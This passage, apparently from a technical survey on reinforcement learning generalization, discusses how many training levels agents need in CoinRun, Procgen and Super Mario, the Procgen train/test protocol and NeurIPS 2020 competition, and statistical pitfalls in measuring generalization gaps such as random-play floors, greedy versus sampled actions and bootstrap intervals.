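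CoinRun-Platforms, the second game, has several coins scattered across the platforms of a larger level with moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. Because the game is much harder, each agent trained for 2 billion steps.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
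| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 |

The gap has almost disappeared by 6,400 levels, but with more levels the test score still rises from 11.4 to 15.9, an improvement of 40%. Closing the gap therefore takes far fewer levels than making the agent as good as possible.

As the number of training levels grows, the training score in the table first falls, because 1,600 levels are harder to memorize than 100. It then rises, and agents trained on an unbounded set of levels get a better training score than those trained on only 100. This is surprising because a larger training set usually makes the training score worse in supervised learning.

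Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which easy levels prepare the agent for hard ones even though nobody puts them in order. On an easy level, even a clumsy agent picks up a few coins, and in doing so learns to jump between platforms. With that skill, it then earns its first coins on a harder level, where random button presses would have earned nothing. This works only if the agent learns something that transfers to other levels. With 100 levels, it can memorize a route through each, and those routes are useless elsewhere. With 100,000, it gains little from memorizing any single level, so the changes that raise its score are mostly ones that help on many levels at once, including difficult levels in the training set. The agents with 1,600 levels seem to have too many levels to memorize well and too few to learn the general skills properly.

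The first part of this explanation, that skills transfer between training levels, has indirect support from the random-reward mazes of the previous section. No knowledge of which objects to collect could transfer between those levels, and the training score only fell as levels were added. The second part, that the mix of easy and hard levels matters, is plausible but has weaker support. In RandomMazes, where maze sizes vary a lot, the training score also rose, from 92% to 99%. But Cobbe and colleagues didn't train agents on levels of equal difficulty to see whether the rise would vanish, so transfer alone might account for it. They later found rising training scores in many games in the Procgen Benchmark and gave the same explanation.

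The scores in the table also depend on when training stopped. CoinRun-Platforms agents trained on unrestricted levels kept improving until about 6 billion steps, when they averaged 20 points per level. The 16.0 in the table is the score after about 2 billion steps.

### Tasks that need only a few seeds

Some standard continuous control tasks, where the agent moves a simulated machine, need very few training levels. Amy Zhang and colleagues trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a pendulum with two links, about 10 seeds were enough. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position varies with the seed. Average return on the test seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −53 after 5 and −50 after 100, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first five.

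A seed changes much less here than in CoinRun. It sets the starting position and perhaps the location of a target, but the machine, the physics and the surroundings are always the same. An agent may need only five well-spread targets to learn most of what there is to know about where the box can be.

Small changes to a task can still considerably raise the number of training levels an agent needs. Zhang and colleagues made a version of Thrower with five boxes in random places and a label indicating which one counts. Agents trained on 100 seeds still overfitted. In Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, agents clearly overfitted when they worked from images but showed no overfitting when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole. In another task, agents had to uncover a hidden photograph or handwritten digit piece by piece and name it. A gap between training and test performance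 remained even with 10,000 training images, because natural images contain far more irrelevant detail than simulated ones, which an agent can memorize.

Harder games don't necessarily need more training levels. NetHack is a complex dungeon game, yet *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports that the performance gap between training seeds and 100 held-out seeds became narrow with about 1,000 training seeds. A narrow gap is a looser standard than the closed gap in RandomMazes. One NetHack seed probably also offers more variety than one small maze, so an agent needs fewer of them.

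### Super Mario with up to 50,000 levels

The most recent of these experiments was on *Super Mario Bros.*, which researchers have used to test game-playing programs for well over a decade. Many of the strong programs plan ahead with a fast simulation of the game. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) asked whether PPO agents that react only to what they observe can win unseen levels, and how many training levels they need to do so.

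Three types of agent were trained on each of four pools, containing 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated levels. All three types earned 1 point for every new stretch of 16 tiles and 5 points for finishing the level. The "runner" earned only these points, while the "killer" also earned a bonus for defeating enemies and the "collector" for picking up coins and power-ups. The network and the total number of training steps were the same for every agent. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 held-out levels that each agent won.

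| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

A level counted as won if the agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so these percentages can be much higher than the success rate for a single attempt. An agent that wins a level with probability q per attempt wins at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is about 65% when q = 0.1. An agent with a 10% chance on every level would therefore score about the same as the real one, as would an agent that always won 65% of the levels and always lost the others. From the published score, we can conclude only that the true success rate for a single attempt is between about 10% and 65%. Comparisons between pool sizes are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because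 the same rule applied to every agent.

Arimura and colleagues also kept only test levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies, so that the collector had coins to collect and the killer had enemies to kill. They don't describe such a filter for the training levels, so the test levels may have more coins and enemies than the average training level. That would make the experiment slightly different from CoinRun's, where both sets come from the same distribution. They give win rates only for held-out levels, so readers can't calculate the gap between training and test performance.

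Even so, the three columns are informative because only the reward differs between them. With the increase to 50,000 levels, the runner gained almost nothing, the collector gained another 10 points and the killer lost 14. The killer also defeated a smaller share of enemies than before, so it didn't give up victories to defeat more of them.

Arimura and colleagues suggest that the training budget may explain the drop. With 50,000 levels, an agent visits each one less often, and fighting enemies is risky behaviour that may take more practice to get right. Rare visits don't have to hurt performance, since the unbounded agent in CoinRun saw nearly every level only once and did best. But CoinRun agents had enough steps to master the game, and the killer perhaps did not. Training the killer for longer on the same 50,000 levels would test this explanation. Until someone does, the drop is a reason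 not to treat a curve of this kind as a property of the game alone.

### Counting levels and varying them

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the task (including its reward), the network, the training budget and the variety of the levels, which a count doesn't measure. If a maze generator produced only ten layouts in thousands of colours, an agent trained on 10,000 seeds would learn a lot about colours and very little about layouts. Arimura and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their study, which varied the number of levels without measuring how much they differed.

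Hilton and colleagues point out that CoinRun's generator randomizes the layout of each level but reuses the same few visual patterns. Their well-trained network had features that detected coins, buzzsaws and enemies wherever they appeared, but its earliest layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour combinations. This memorization doesn't hurt performance on held-out CoinRun levels, which have the same colours, so training on more levels from this generator wouldn't discourage it.

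Two studies from 2026 come closer to separating the effect of number from that of variety, though both use language models that can process images and neither involves levels of a simple game. In *DeliveryGym*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to work as a courier, accepting and delivering orders in a simulated city. The agent always practised on 2,400 shifts. Enlarging the pool of possible shifts in one city from 200 to 144,000 raised its income in the evaluation by 47%, while going from one city map to eight raised it by 61%. Going from four maps to eight added 14%, slightly more than the 11% from enlarging the pool of shifts 45-fold, from 3,200 to 144,000.

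The comparison is rough because the two series are separate experiments, but the last 11% is still interesting because the number of different shifts the agent practised grew far less than 45-fold. An agent that plays 2,400 shifts can meet at most 2,400 different ones, however large the pool is, so most of the 144,000 configurations could have had no direct effect on its training.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 200 environments that were different tasks rather than variants of one. With total computation fixed, adding environments sometimes lowered performance, and a selection of 30 could do better than all 200. They chose the 30 to cover as many abilities as possible while avoiding environments that resembled each other or pushed the network's weights in opposite directions. CoinRun levels share the same rules, so they should conflict much less,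 but near-duplicate levels add as little to a training set as near-duplicate tasks do.

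## The Procgen Benchmark and its rules for separating training from test

CoinRun is a single game, so findings about it may not carry over to others. In December 2019, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released the Procgen Benchmark, a set of sixteen games with generated levels, including a revised CoinRun. The earlier Atari benchmark has dozens of very different games, but each one is the same every time. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to combine that variety of games with CoinRun's practically endless supply of levels.

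### Sixteen games with one interface

Every Procgen game gives the agent a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and accepts the same 15 button combinations as actions, although some do nothing in some games. Researchers can therefore use the same network and training settings for all sixteen games, but they normally train a separate agent for each one. The default network is the IMPALA-CNN from the CoinRun experiments, because smaller networks often fail to learn such varied levels.

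The seed determines different features in different games. In FruitBot, a robot steers through gaps in a series of walls, collecting fruit and avoiding other objects. The generator chooses the size of each gap and where to place the objects and a locked gate. In Heist, the agent looks for a gem behind coloured locks in a maze. The generator builds the maze with Kruskal's algorithm, as in RandomMazes, and places the locks and keys at random while keeping the level solvable. In Bossfight, a small spaceship fights a much larger boss ship, and the seed determines the boss's health and the order of its attacks. In every game, the generator also picks backgrounds and images for objects, though some games have more of these to choose from than others.

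Once the seed is fixed, the same actions always lead to the same result. Even the enemies in Chaser, a maze game modelled on *Ms. Pac-Man*, make "random" decisions determined by the seed. Random levels prevent an agent from memorizing a sequence of actions only when the supply of levels is unlimited. The official documentation, PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark*, contrasts Procgen with older games that allow such memorization, and describes it as impossible in Procgen simply because the levels are random.

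Each game has an easy and a hard mode. These names describe the whole distribution of levels, so hard mode still produces some easy levels. CoinRun is harder than in the earlier experiments because the new version no longer paints the character's speed onto the image, so its scores are not comparable with those in the previous section.

Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, but the documentation on PyPI lists an exception in Jumper, a game where a rabbit searches for a carrot. In about 7% of Jumper levels, a bug starts the rabbit on top of either an obstacle or the carrot, and the episode ends after one step, nearly always without a reward. A perfect agent would therefore average about 9.3 points, not the nominal maximum of 10. The developers left such bugs in place to keep new results comparable with published ones.

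### How the split works

To measure generalization in Procgen, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode. It then plays levels from the full distribution without further training.

Cobbe and colleagues say that the hard-mode training length of 200 million steps is arbitrary and follows the custom for Atari. Training takes about 24 GPU-hours per game in hard mode, compared with 3 in easy mode. A single run of all sixteen games therefore takes about 384 GPU-hours in hard mode and 48 in easy mode, which helps explain why many later papers use easy mode.

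The benchmark also measures sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given number of steps. For this, the agent both trains and tests on the full distribution of levels. Cobbe and colleagues used this setup to compare PPO with Rainbow, a successor to DQN. PPO performed much more consistently across the games, though Rainbow was clearly better in several. These scores don't measure overfitting to a training set, because the agent keeps encountering new levels throughout training.

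Two settings control which levels an agent can encounter. `start_level` is the lowest seed in use, and `num_levels` is the number of different levels, with 0 meaning unlimited. The table shows the settings for the usual sets and two alternatives.

| Set of levels | `start_level` | `num_levels` | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training set | 0 | 500 | 0–499 |
| Easy training set | 0 | 200 | 0–199 |
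| A different training set, suggested in OpenAI's code | 1000 | 500 | 1000–1499 |
| Full distribution, for testing | 0 | 0 | all |
| Keshari's held-out set | 1000 | 100 | 1000–1099 |

Cobbe and colleagues published training code that can run tests during training. Their commands for the generalization experiments make every second parallel worker a test worker, much like the fifth worker in the 2018 maze study.

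Nothing in the documentation indicates that an unlimited test set excludes the training seeds. With a start level of 0, seeds 0 to 499 can still appear as test levels, so the standard protocol's test set is not strictly held-out. The overlap is negligible, though, as in the CoinRun experiment. According to a reply in *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*, a thread on a Procgen competition's forum, each game has 2³² levels, so a random test level has about a 1 in 8.6 million chance of being one of 500 training levels.

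Papers differ on whether to exclude the training levels from the test. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes sampling from the full distribution as the standard protocol. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) tests on all levels except the training levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives its test range as level 201 upwards. These three choices should produce practically identical scores. Keshari's set of 100 levels also rules out overlap, but the result then depends more on which levels the generator happens to build.

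### Normalized return

The sixteen games have very different score ranges. The maximum is 40 in BigFish, for instance, and 10 in Maze. To average across games, Cobbe and colleagues first convert each raw return R to a normalized return:

normalized return = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin).

Rmin and Rmax are constants for each game and mode. Rmax is roughly the best achievable score. For most games the researchers worked it out from the rules or from a sample of levels, but for StarPilot and FruitBot they used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps. Rmin is the score an agent can learn to get without seeing anything, which they measured by training a policy with its observations blanked out.

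In CoinRun, Rmin is 5 and Rmax is 10. The coin is worth 10 points, so an Rmin of 5 means that a blind agent completes about half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping. If an agent averages 9.5 on its training levels and 8 on new ones, its normalized returns are (9.5 − 5)/5 = 0.9 and (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6, a gap of 0.3.

The normalization constants affect the size of the gap. In Leaper, a game like *Frogger*, Rmin in hard mode is only 1.5, so the same raw returns of 9.5 and 8 would become 0.94 and 0.76, a gap of only 0.18. Random play can also score below zero after normalization. Keshari found that it scored −0.34 in CoinRun's easy mode.

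### From 100 levels to 100,000

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment on all sixteen games. For each game, they trained PPO agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 hard levels, with 200 million steps and four training runs for each set. The agents strongly overfit the small sets in almost every game, and in some games the gap between training and test scores did not close until the set had about 10,000 levels.

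OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), gives a much lower figure of 500 to 1,000 levels for all the games, but that is how many agents need before they generalize to new levels at all, not how many they need to close the gap. The standard training set has 500 levels, as in CoinRun. This is deliberately near the bottom of the range, and most games still show a large gap with this many levels.

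A few games have a small gap between training and test scores at 500 levels only because the agents play badly on the training levels too. In many games, training scores also rose once the training set was large enough, as they had in CoinRun-Platforms.

### A fixed sequence of levels

Most Atari games start the same way every time, and an agent sees later parts only if it survives the earlier ones. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this in Procgen. An episode normally consists of one random level from the training set, but in this experiment every episode began on the same first level. Completing a level took the agent to the next one in a fixed order, and the episode ended as soon as the agent failed. The sequence had no last level, but agents rarely got beyond the twentieth in any game, even though the researchers used easy mode to make training more manageable.

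On the fixed sequence, the agents learned to play the first several levels competently in most games, and their rising scores looked like ordinary progress. Cobbe and colleagues then tested the agents on randomly chosen sequences. Scores were so much lower that the researchers concluded the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general.

This is consistent with the results for different numbers of levels. Agents rarely get past the twentieth level of the sequence, so they train on far fewer levels than the 100 at which agents already overfitted strongly. They also practice these levels very unevenly, because they play the first level in every episode and the twentieth in hardly any.

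However, the scoring exaggerates the difference. An agent that completes each level with probability q completes q/(1 − q) levels on average before it fails, which is 19 levels when q = 0.95 but only one when q = 0.5. In games where most of the reward comes from finishing levels, an agent that could complete half of all new levels would therefore still score far lower on them than in training. The experiment shows that the agents were far from competent on new levels, but they may still have learned something that helped them there.

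This result shows that a steadily rising score on a fixed sequence of levels is poor evidence that an agent has learned to play the game, but it doesn't measure how much agents memorize in Atari games, which differ from Procgen games in other ways.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe a competition that used Procgen at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Its 545 participants made 4,805 submissions. They had to submit training code rather than trained agents, and the organizers ran the code separately on each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor.

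The organizers also built four new games, called Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone, and kept them hidden from the participants. The submitted code still trained on these games before the test, so they measured whether a learning method worked on games its designers couldn't have tuned it for, not whether a finished policy could play an unfamiliar game. Whiteson and colleagues had proposed a similar protection against environment overfitting in 2011, with secret environments and a third party running the test.

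A warm-up round used only CoinRun. The first full round used CoinRun, BigFish, Miner and a hidden environment, Caterpillar, which counted for half of the score. Neither round limited the number of training levels. In *Selecting seeds during training*, a participant named Leckofunny wanted to choose the seeds for each worker, and Mohanty explained that the limit of 200 levels would come in the second round.

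That round had six public games, each worth 1/12 of the score, and all four hidden games, each worth 1/8, so the hidden games again made up half of the total. The organizers tested agents on 1,000 random levels of each game. On the forum, they told another participant, the_raven_chaser, that their test runs used unlimited levels with a start level of 0, in easy mode. They therefore did not exclude the training levels from the test, but relied on the low chance of drawing one, as the standard protocol does.

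The ten best teams went on to a final evaluation on all twenty games, where the hidden games counted for only a fifth of the score. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game in the generalization track and on unlimited levels in the sample efficiency track. The score was the normalized return averaged over the games, and the best of three trials counted, which favours entries with variable results. The table shows some of the final scores.

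| Entry | Base algorithm | Score with 200 training levels (rank) | Score with unlimited training levels (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.61 (1) | 0.77 (1) |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.53 (2) | 0.67 (7) |
| Gamma | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.49 (5) | 0.72 (3) |
| João Schapke | P3O | 0.44 (8) | 0.73 (2) |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.20 (11) | 0.37 (11) |

TRI won both tracks with Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO that partly separates learning what to do from learning to predict rewards. MSRL came second in the generalization track using the basic PPO algorithm. Its gains came from a penalty on large weights and a careful search for better settings, including network size, and its score was more than two and a half times the baseline's. The baseline followed the original Procgen implementation, whose recommended training length is at least 25 million steps,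 so part of the improvement may have come from settings that suited a run of 8 million steps.

The ranks also show that doing well with unlimited levels doesn't guarantee doing well with 200. João Schapke came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200. The difference between the two columns shows roughly how much each entry's score dropped when it had fewer levels to learn from. It is only a rough measure because teams could submit different code for each track, and it is not a generalization gap because both columns contain test scores.

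### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original split to evaluate new methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, used the easy protocol to test an algorithm from the same family as DQN. Its mean normalized return on new levels was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the original PPO agents. That is still not a high score for Procgen. TRI had already reached 0.61 in 2020 after training on 200 levels for a third as many steps, though it was tested on a slightly different set of games and its score was the best of three trials.

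*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) used the hard protocol to train agents on 500 levels of four games, and added a penalty for complicated policies. The penalty raised final performance in three of the games and sped up learning in the fourth, Jumper.

Güzel and colleagues used the split differently, because their agents never played the training levels. The researchers recorded a million steps per game on 200 levels, using players that ranged from random to expert. They then trained a neural network to predict the next image from the previous images and actions, and the agents practised inside this learned simulation. On new CoinRun levels, the agents averaged 6.20, compared with 5.31 for the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings. On the normalized scale, those scores are only 0.24 and 0.06.

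Other papers use the games mainly as a varied set of tasks. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) uses six to study whether training is stable, and *LAFP* (2026) uses all sixteen to compare policies that work with a learned code for actions.

A Procgen score in a recent paper may come from the training levels rather than new ones. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains its agents on 200 fixed levels, half of them easy and half hard, and takes their final scores from the same levels. Such scores are a reasonable way to compare how well algorithms learn, but they would not reveal memorization. Testing on new levels is still the usual practice. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that eleven tested on held-out levels, while the twelfth trained on the full distribution.

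### What Procgen leaves out

Cobbe and colleagues kept the need for memory low so that poor scores would reflect trouble with learning and generalization. In the default games, agents without memory do about as well as agents with it. Several games also have a memory mode with larger worlds (the researchers count six such games but name seven). In some of them, including Maze and Heist, the agent sees only a small area around itself and has to remember where it has been. These versions are much harder, and the standard scores don't include them.

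The default games also don't need special exploration methods, because ordinary agents find enough rewards by trying things out. That changes if training is restricted to a single difficult level. In each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues picked a level where random actions almost never lead to a reward. Their PPO agents still averaged zero after 200 million steps. This exploration mode doesn't measure generalization, because it has no test on new levels.

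The player is the only learning agent in a Procgen game, and the game's code controls its opponents. Chaser's enemies and Bossfight's boss can present an agent with unfamiliar situations on a new level, but they don't learn from its play or adapt to exploit weaknesses in its policy.

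## How to measure and interpret a generalization gap

The generalization gap alone doesn't show how well an agent plays. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of about zero. They recommend judging agents mainly by their held-out return and using the gap as a secondary measure, for instance to choose between algorithms with nearly equal held-out returns.

### Why a gap grows or shrinks

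In September 2026, Keshari published measurements of PPO agents trained on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps. Other agents trained for 25 million steps in three of the games, and the generalization gap was wider in all three, but for different reasons. The last column of the table gives the random floor, the return on the held-out levels of a policy that picks every action uniformly at random.

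| Game and training steps | Training return | Held-out return | Gap | Random floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| StarPilot, 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Heist, 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |
| Heist, 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |
| FruitBot, 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 |
| FruitBot, 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 | −2.66 |

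In StarPilot, held-out return rose by half, but training return rose even more. In Heist, training return rose while held-out return stood still, and in FruitBot held-out return fell by about 2 points. Judging by the gaps alone, longer training made the StarPilot agents worse at generalizing, although they had become much better at new levels. (The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length may not explain all of these changes.)

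A gap near zero can be just as misleading. After 8 million steps, Keshari's CoinRun agents scored 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on held-out levels. They completed about 57% of the levels in each set, not much more than the half that a blind agent can complete.

Methods with similar gaps can also differ in how well they play new levels. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You et al., 2024) compared methods that learn from recordings of Procgen play. When the recordings mixed expert and mediocre play, all the methods had similar gaps on average, but behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had the highest return on held-out levels.

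Kirk and colleagues see a use for the gap when a benchmark differs from the setting where people will use the agent. A user might then prefer an algorithm with a lower held-out return but a small gap, because its training performance may be a better guide to how it will perform elsewhere. This only works if the gap stays small in the new setting, which a test on levels from the same generator can't establish.

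### Comparing agents with random play

For each of the eight games, Keshari trained six agents for 8 million steps. Three used the standard IMPALA-CNN and three a variant that combines image features at several scales. Each agent played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a set of 100 held-out levels. A random policy then played the same sampled levels under the same test code, and this run took only minutes.

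Procgen's normalized return uses a fixed lower reference score for each game. Measuring the score of random play separately on the training and held-out levels can also show whether one set is easier. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels, a gap of 0.39 without any learning. Each score has a standard error of 0.24, so the difference could easily be chance. But the trained agents played the same sampled levels, so part of their gap of 1.54 may come from a difference in difficulty rather than from what they learned.

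Heist gives a reward of 10 for a completed level and 0 otherwise, so the held-out return of 2.88 means that the agents completed about 29% of new levels. Random play completed about 32%. The difference is too small to show that the agents were worse than random, but there is no evidence that they had learned anything useful for new levels. After 25 million steps, agents completed 69% of their training levels, compared with 35% for random play, but still only 30% of the held-out levels. Keshari notes that the easy-mode Heist curve that Cobbe and colleagues published also ends near a return of 2 on new levels, so this failure isn't unique to Keshari's agents.

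Gaps are also a poor way to compare methods when test scores are near the floor set by random play. After the longer training, IMPALA-CNN's gap in Heist was 1.06 larger than the variant's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But both networks scored close to random play on held-out levels, so the variant's smaller gap is weak evidence that it generalizes better.

On held-out levels, the agents clearly beat random play in five of the eight games (StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball). The results for BigFish and Bossfight were inconclusive with only six runs. Beating random play is also a weak test. The Dodgeball agents averaged 1.09, compared with 0.47 for random play, but the policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained without any view of the game scored about 1.5. Keshari acknowledges that such a policy would be a stricter reference.

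### Sampled and greedy action selection

A policy outputs a probability for each action, so a tester has to decide how the agent picks one. It can sample from these probabilities, as PPO does during training, or always take the most probable action, which is called greedy selection. The choice hardly matters if one action nearly always has a probability of 99%, but it can matter a great deal if the top two actions have probabilities of 30% and 25%.

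Keshari tested the same agents on the same levels with both sampled and greedy selection. In Miner, where the agent digs through dirt for diamonds, sampled selection gave a held-out return of 5.93, about five times the floor of 1.17. Greedy selection gave 0.60, about half the floor, and was below the floor in all six runs. A researcher who tested only with greedy selection would have concluded that these agents were worse than random.

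The likely explanation is that greedy agents get stuck. Suppose that on some square the most probable action, at 30%, is to walk into a wall. A greedy agent tries this, the picture doesn't change, and it makes the same choice until the episode ends. A sampling agent does something else 70% of the time and soon gets away. (Random choices can also be a sensible hedge for an agent that can't tell what kind of level it is in.)

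Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 button combinations do the same thing. In Miner, three of them move left. If a policy gives each of these a probability of 15% and "up" 20%, sampling moves left 45% of the time, but greedy selection always chooses "up". Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest. The greedy agents did no better, with held-out returns of 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist, so duplicate actions are probably not the main cause. The test is imperfect, because the change should have made little difference in StarPilot but lowered the return there from 17.89 to 14.70.

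Greedy action selection doesn't always score lower than sampling. In FruitBot, it scored 25.79 on held-out levels, compared with 22.89 for sampling, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other. The selection method also changes the generalization gap. In Miner, the gap was 1.55 with sampling and 0.61 with greedy selection, but the greedy gap was smaller only because the greedy agents did badly on both training and held-out levels.

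In the audit of twelve earlier projects, Keshari also checked how agents chose their actions during testing. All eleven projects that tested on held-out levels sampled actions for their policy-gradient agents (the family that includes PPO). In nine of them, the test code didn't set this rule explicitly, so sampling came from a default setting or from the training code. Six reported a running average of recent test episodes during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy. None of the projects treated training and held-out levels differently, so each gap compares scores measured in the same way. The audit covered code rather than published results, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong.

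It is uncertain how far these findings extend to better agents. Keshari used one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, and the main training runs were about a third of the recommended length. The agents' mean normalized return on held-out levels was only 0.19, and in CoinRun and Bossfight they were clearly weaker than Cobbe and colleagues' agents after the same number of steps. The action rule matters most when a policy spreads its probability across many actions, as weak policies probably do more often. In StarPilot, where the policies spread their probability least, the difference between the two rules was within the noise. But in Heist, greedy agents still scored only 0.92 on held-out levels after 25 million steps, far below random play.

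### Four sources of error

Every return is an estimate that depends on chance in the training run, the choice of training and test levels, and the actions in each episode. Playing more episodes on the same levels averages out only the randomness in the actions.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of all the levels that a generator can produce, and a researcher tests it once on each of n independently drawn levels. The standard error of the measured success rate is

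standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n), with p = 0.8.

If an agent's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of its measured rate on 100 randomly sampled held-out levels is 4 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a result between 72% and 88%. With 10,000 levels, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the range shrinks to between 79.2% and 80.8%. Noise in the smaller test could easily hide a real improvement of 3 points.

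Playing 100 levels 100 times each also makes 10,000 episodes, but it doesn't give the same precision. If the agent always completes 80 of those levels and never completes the other 20, the repeats add no information and the standard error is still about 4 points. More generally, with L levels and k episodes on each,

(standard error)² = V_levels/L + V_episodes/(L × k),

where V_levels is the variance of the agent's expected result from level to level and V_episodes is its average variance between episodes on one level. Only V_episodes shrinks in importance as k grows. With greedy selection in Procgen it is zero from the start, because the games are deterministic and every repeat is identical. Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions belong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors can be more than three times as large once the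 calculation allows for such clusters.

The simple formula can fail on small tests. If an agent completes all 20 of its test levels, the estimated standard error is zero, even though an agent with a true success rate of 86% would complete all 20 about one time in twenty. This kind of formula is usually justified by the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on that theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

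Keshari's results show how much the draw of test levels can matter. Each draw consisted of 128 episodes on levels picked at random from the 100 held-out ones, so it would miss about 28 of them on average. Procgen makes a new draw every time unless researchers fix the random seed for this choice. Keshari compared the two networks' held-out returns in Heist after 25 million steps on three draws. The p-value, the probability of at least as large a difference if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a researcher could have reported a difference or found none, depending on the draw. Keshari averaged the three draws, which makes the result more stable, but they all came from the same 100 levels, and the result might have been different with another 100.

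Procgen papers rarely vary the training levels. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on the standard 200 easy levels and tested on levels from seed 200 upwards. Using the same training levels makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on those particular 200. The original CoinRun results are less affected by this problem because each repetition used new training sets.

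Training runs differ even when the levels are the same. Keshari's three StarPilot runs with the variant network averaged 19.47 on held-out levels after 8 million steps, with a standard error of 2.05. This implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 between runs. Testing one of these agents on a million levels would measure that agent's performance very precisely but give little information about the method that produced it.

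### Intervals from a few training runs

Training runs take much more compute than test episodes. Even in easy mode, ten runs on each of the sixteen Procgen games take about 480 GPU-hours at the standard training length. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the scale of typical experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence.

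Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that most papers use three to ten runs and compare averages or medians without showing how uncertain they are. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median scores varied so much between groups that reliable comparisons would have needed 50 to 100 runs.

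Few researchers can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from a stratified bootstrap. Suppose a researcher has ten runs for each of sixteen games. A program draws ten runs at random from each game's ten, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the overall score from these 160 results, then repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the overall scores. Combining games makes the interval more reliable, since three runs of a single game allow only ten different resamples. In tests on Atari, the intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

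*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the interquartile mean as the overall score. With 160 results, it averages what remains after dropping the lowest 40 and the highest 40. A single outlier then has little influence, and the estimate is more precise than a median. In a generalization test, however, the dropped lowest quarter may contain the games in which agents fail on new levels. The paper also recommends plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which keeps those failures visible.

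Agarwal and colleagues used published Procgen results, with ten runs per game, to estimate the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game, where 50% means that neither has an advantage. UCB-DrAC, which trains agents on altered images, had only a 40% to 50% probability of beating *Prioritized Level Replay*, which picks the levels an agent practises on. For several other published improvements, the probability was 50% to 70%. This measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a method could score well by winning narrowly in most games while losing badly in a few.

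Many Procgen papers divided each game's score by PPO's score, which let a few games dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues prefer Procgen's original normalization. They compute confidence intervals by resampling runs, so if all runs used the same training and test levels, the intervals don't reflect how the results would change with other levels.

### How held-out levels wear out

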